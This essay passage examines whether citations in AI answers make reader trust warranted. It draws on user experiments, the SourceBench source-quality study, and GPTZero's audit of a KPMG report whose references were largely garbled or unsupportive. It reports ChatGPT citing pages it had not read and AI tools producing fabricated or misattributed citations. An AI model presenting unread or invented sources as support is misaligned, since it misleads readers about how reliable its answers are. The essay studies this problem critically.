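More trust is good for readers only if it is *warranted*, meaning that it rests on something that makes the answer more likely to be right, such as having read the source or knowing that the system is reliable.

A reader can have some grounds without opening a link. Links suggest that the system searched the web, and searching often helps. When Miroyan and colleagues entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without search against models that had it, the search models won 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. (Some of those votes may have been for the citations themselves.)

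In Ding's experiment, however, that inference would have been wrong, because ChatGPT hadn't read the pages. In Li and Aral's experiment, the text was the same with and without links, so the links didn't make any answer more accurate. Participants who trusted an answer more because of links they hadn't opened had no better reason to trust it than those who saw no links, even if the answer was right.

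None of the three studies measured whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. That would require varying the answers as well as the links, and calculating

discernment = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers.

Suppose readers who see no citations rate their trust in right answers at 7 and in wrong answers at 5, and citations raise these ratings to 8 and 6. Readers now trust both kinds of answer more, but their discernment, the gap between the two ratings, is still 2, so they are no better at spotting mistakes. If citations instead changed the ratings to 8 and 4, readers would trust right answers more and wrong ones less, and discernment would rise to 4.

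### The cost of opening a link

Citations can improve discernment if people read the sources, but participants in Ding's experiment rarely looked at the addresses. They held the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 participants did so at least once. Since a mouse has to pass over a link to click it, participants using a mouse could have opened sources for at most about a tenth of the answers. The true share is probably lower, because some people will have read only the address or moved the mouse there by accident.

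More citations led to more checking. Of the 101 people who saw five citations per answer, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. People were assigned to these groups at random, so the difference isn't just due to suspicious people choosing to check. Some of it may be accidental, though, because five citation numbers are easier to touch by mistake than one.

Participants in Li and Aral's reference group likewise clicked more and spent more time on each answer than those who saw no references. These clicks can't all be visits to sources, since the groups without links also recorded clicks. Neither experiment shows how often people open links in everyday use, when they may have more at stake than paid participants but less time.

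Checking a citation takes effort even when it is correct. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a page can contain the right fact and still be hard to use as evidence. The fact may be hard to find among advertisements. The page may have no date, so the reader can't tell whether a price or a medical guideline is current. It may also not name its author or owner, so the reader has to look elsewhere to decide whether to believe it.

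They scored 3,996 sources from 12 search tools and AI systems on eight scales from 1 to 5. Three scales cover the content's relevance, accuracy and neutrality. The other five cover how recent the page is, who wrote it, who owns it, the site's reputation, and how clear the layout is.

Gensee, an AI search tool, scored very high on relevance but lower on authorship, ownership and reputation. Its users would often find information on the right subject but then have to work out who wrote or published it. GPT-5 ranked first on six of the eight scales, though not on relevance.

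One of the researchers works for the company behind Gensee, which came third overall. A model scored the pages, and on 45 pages that two students had also graded, its average error ranged from 0.37 points for accuracy to 0.91 for how recent the page was. More importantly, *SourceBench* rates pages and doesn't time readers, so the argument about the effort of checking is plausible but still needs testing. An experiment could ask people to check the same fact on a clear page and a cluttered one, and record how long they take and how many give up.

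### KPMG's report

Organisations that publish AI-written text can pass this burden on to their readers. In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with examples of companies and public bodies using AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five were accurate.

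Of the rest, twenty-eight were garbled versions of real sources, typically with a reworded title or the wrong author, and twelve were too vague to match to any source. GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. This table shows the count for each verdict.

| Reference | Supports the claim | Supports it partly | Doesn't support it | Source unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
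| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Garbled (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The form of a reference was a poor guide to whether it supported the claim. Only one of the five accurately written references fully supported its claim, while eleven of the garbled ones did. On the page cited for one claim about AI agents at a Dutch telecoms company, the "agents" were human employees. The source cited for another claim, about a Japanese railway, was a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

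Several organisations disputed what KPMG had written about them. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the bank UBS told the Financial Times that the claims about it were "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of it "not accurate". NHS Greater Manchester said KPMG's account of its AI agents didn't really match the press release it seemed to come from.

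KPMG took the report down while it reviewed how the report had been produced, and a spokesman said the firm takes the accuracy of its publications seriously. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool found the examples and that nobody checked them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) says the tool and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed. GPTZero sells the citation checker it used, but it published its verdict on each reference, so others can test those verdicts.

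Other firms have had similar problems. EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after researchers alleged that it had invented data and references. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes several suspect reports from PwC, the firm whose researchers wrote *Cited but Not Verified*. Deloitte Canada responded differently from KPMG when a newspaper found made-up papers in a health report the firm had written for a provincial government. Deloitte told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its recommendations and would make "a small number of citation corrections". Yet the report had used some of those papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses, so correcting the references wouldn't be enough unless other evidence supported the same conclusions.

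### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

Citations can benefit readers who never open a link if someone else checks the sources, just as food inspections benefit shoppers who inspect nothing themselves. This is the usual reply to the concern that, if most people never open a link, citations help only the few who do and mislead the rest.

Relying on readers to catch bad citations works best when many people read the same text. Suppose 1,000 people read a report, and each has a 1% chance of checking a particular citation and reporting a problem with it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. But if an AI system writes each person a separate answer, about ten people find the problem in their own answer and the other 990 are unprotected, unless the company collects the complaints and fixes the cause.

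KPMG's case suggests that the first calculation is too optimistic even for a published report. In the roughly seven and a half months before GPTZero published its findings, trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it in their answers. Withdrawing a report doesn't remove copies of its claims elsewhere. Experts can miss such errors too. Fortune (2026) describes how peer reviewers for the NeurIPS conference missed hallucinated citations in papers, which GPTZero's software later found.

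Software can check every citation before anyone reads the answer, so checking doesn't depend on a curious reader. But a program that only compared references with real publications would have passed KPMG's five accurate references, four of which didn't fully support their claims, and flagged eleven others that fully supported theirs. Programs that test whether sources support claims also make mistakes. ProvenanceGuard, for example, rejected nearly a third of good claims.

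Readers also need to see the result. Li and Aral tested something close to this by colouring parts of the answers orange where other web pages conflicted with them. Trust fell, though by less when the answers also highlighted well-supported statements in green. Readers evidently respond to warnings, but participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they distrusted the orange statements in particular or became warier of everything. Links raise trust whether or not they are good, and honest warnings lower it, so a company that wants people to trust its product has an incentive to include links and leave out warnings.

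The reply is therefore right about published reports, provided that someone checks early and the correction reaches as many readers as the error did. For answers written for one person, it depends almost entirely on automatic checks. In both cases, citations can help people who never open them, because a checker needs to know which source to compare with the claim. But a reader can't tell from the link alone whether anyone has made the comparison.
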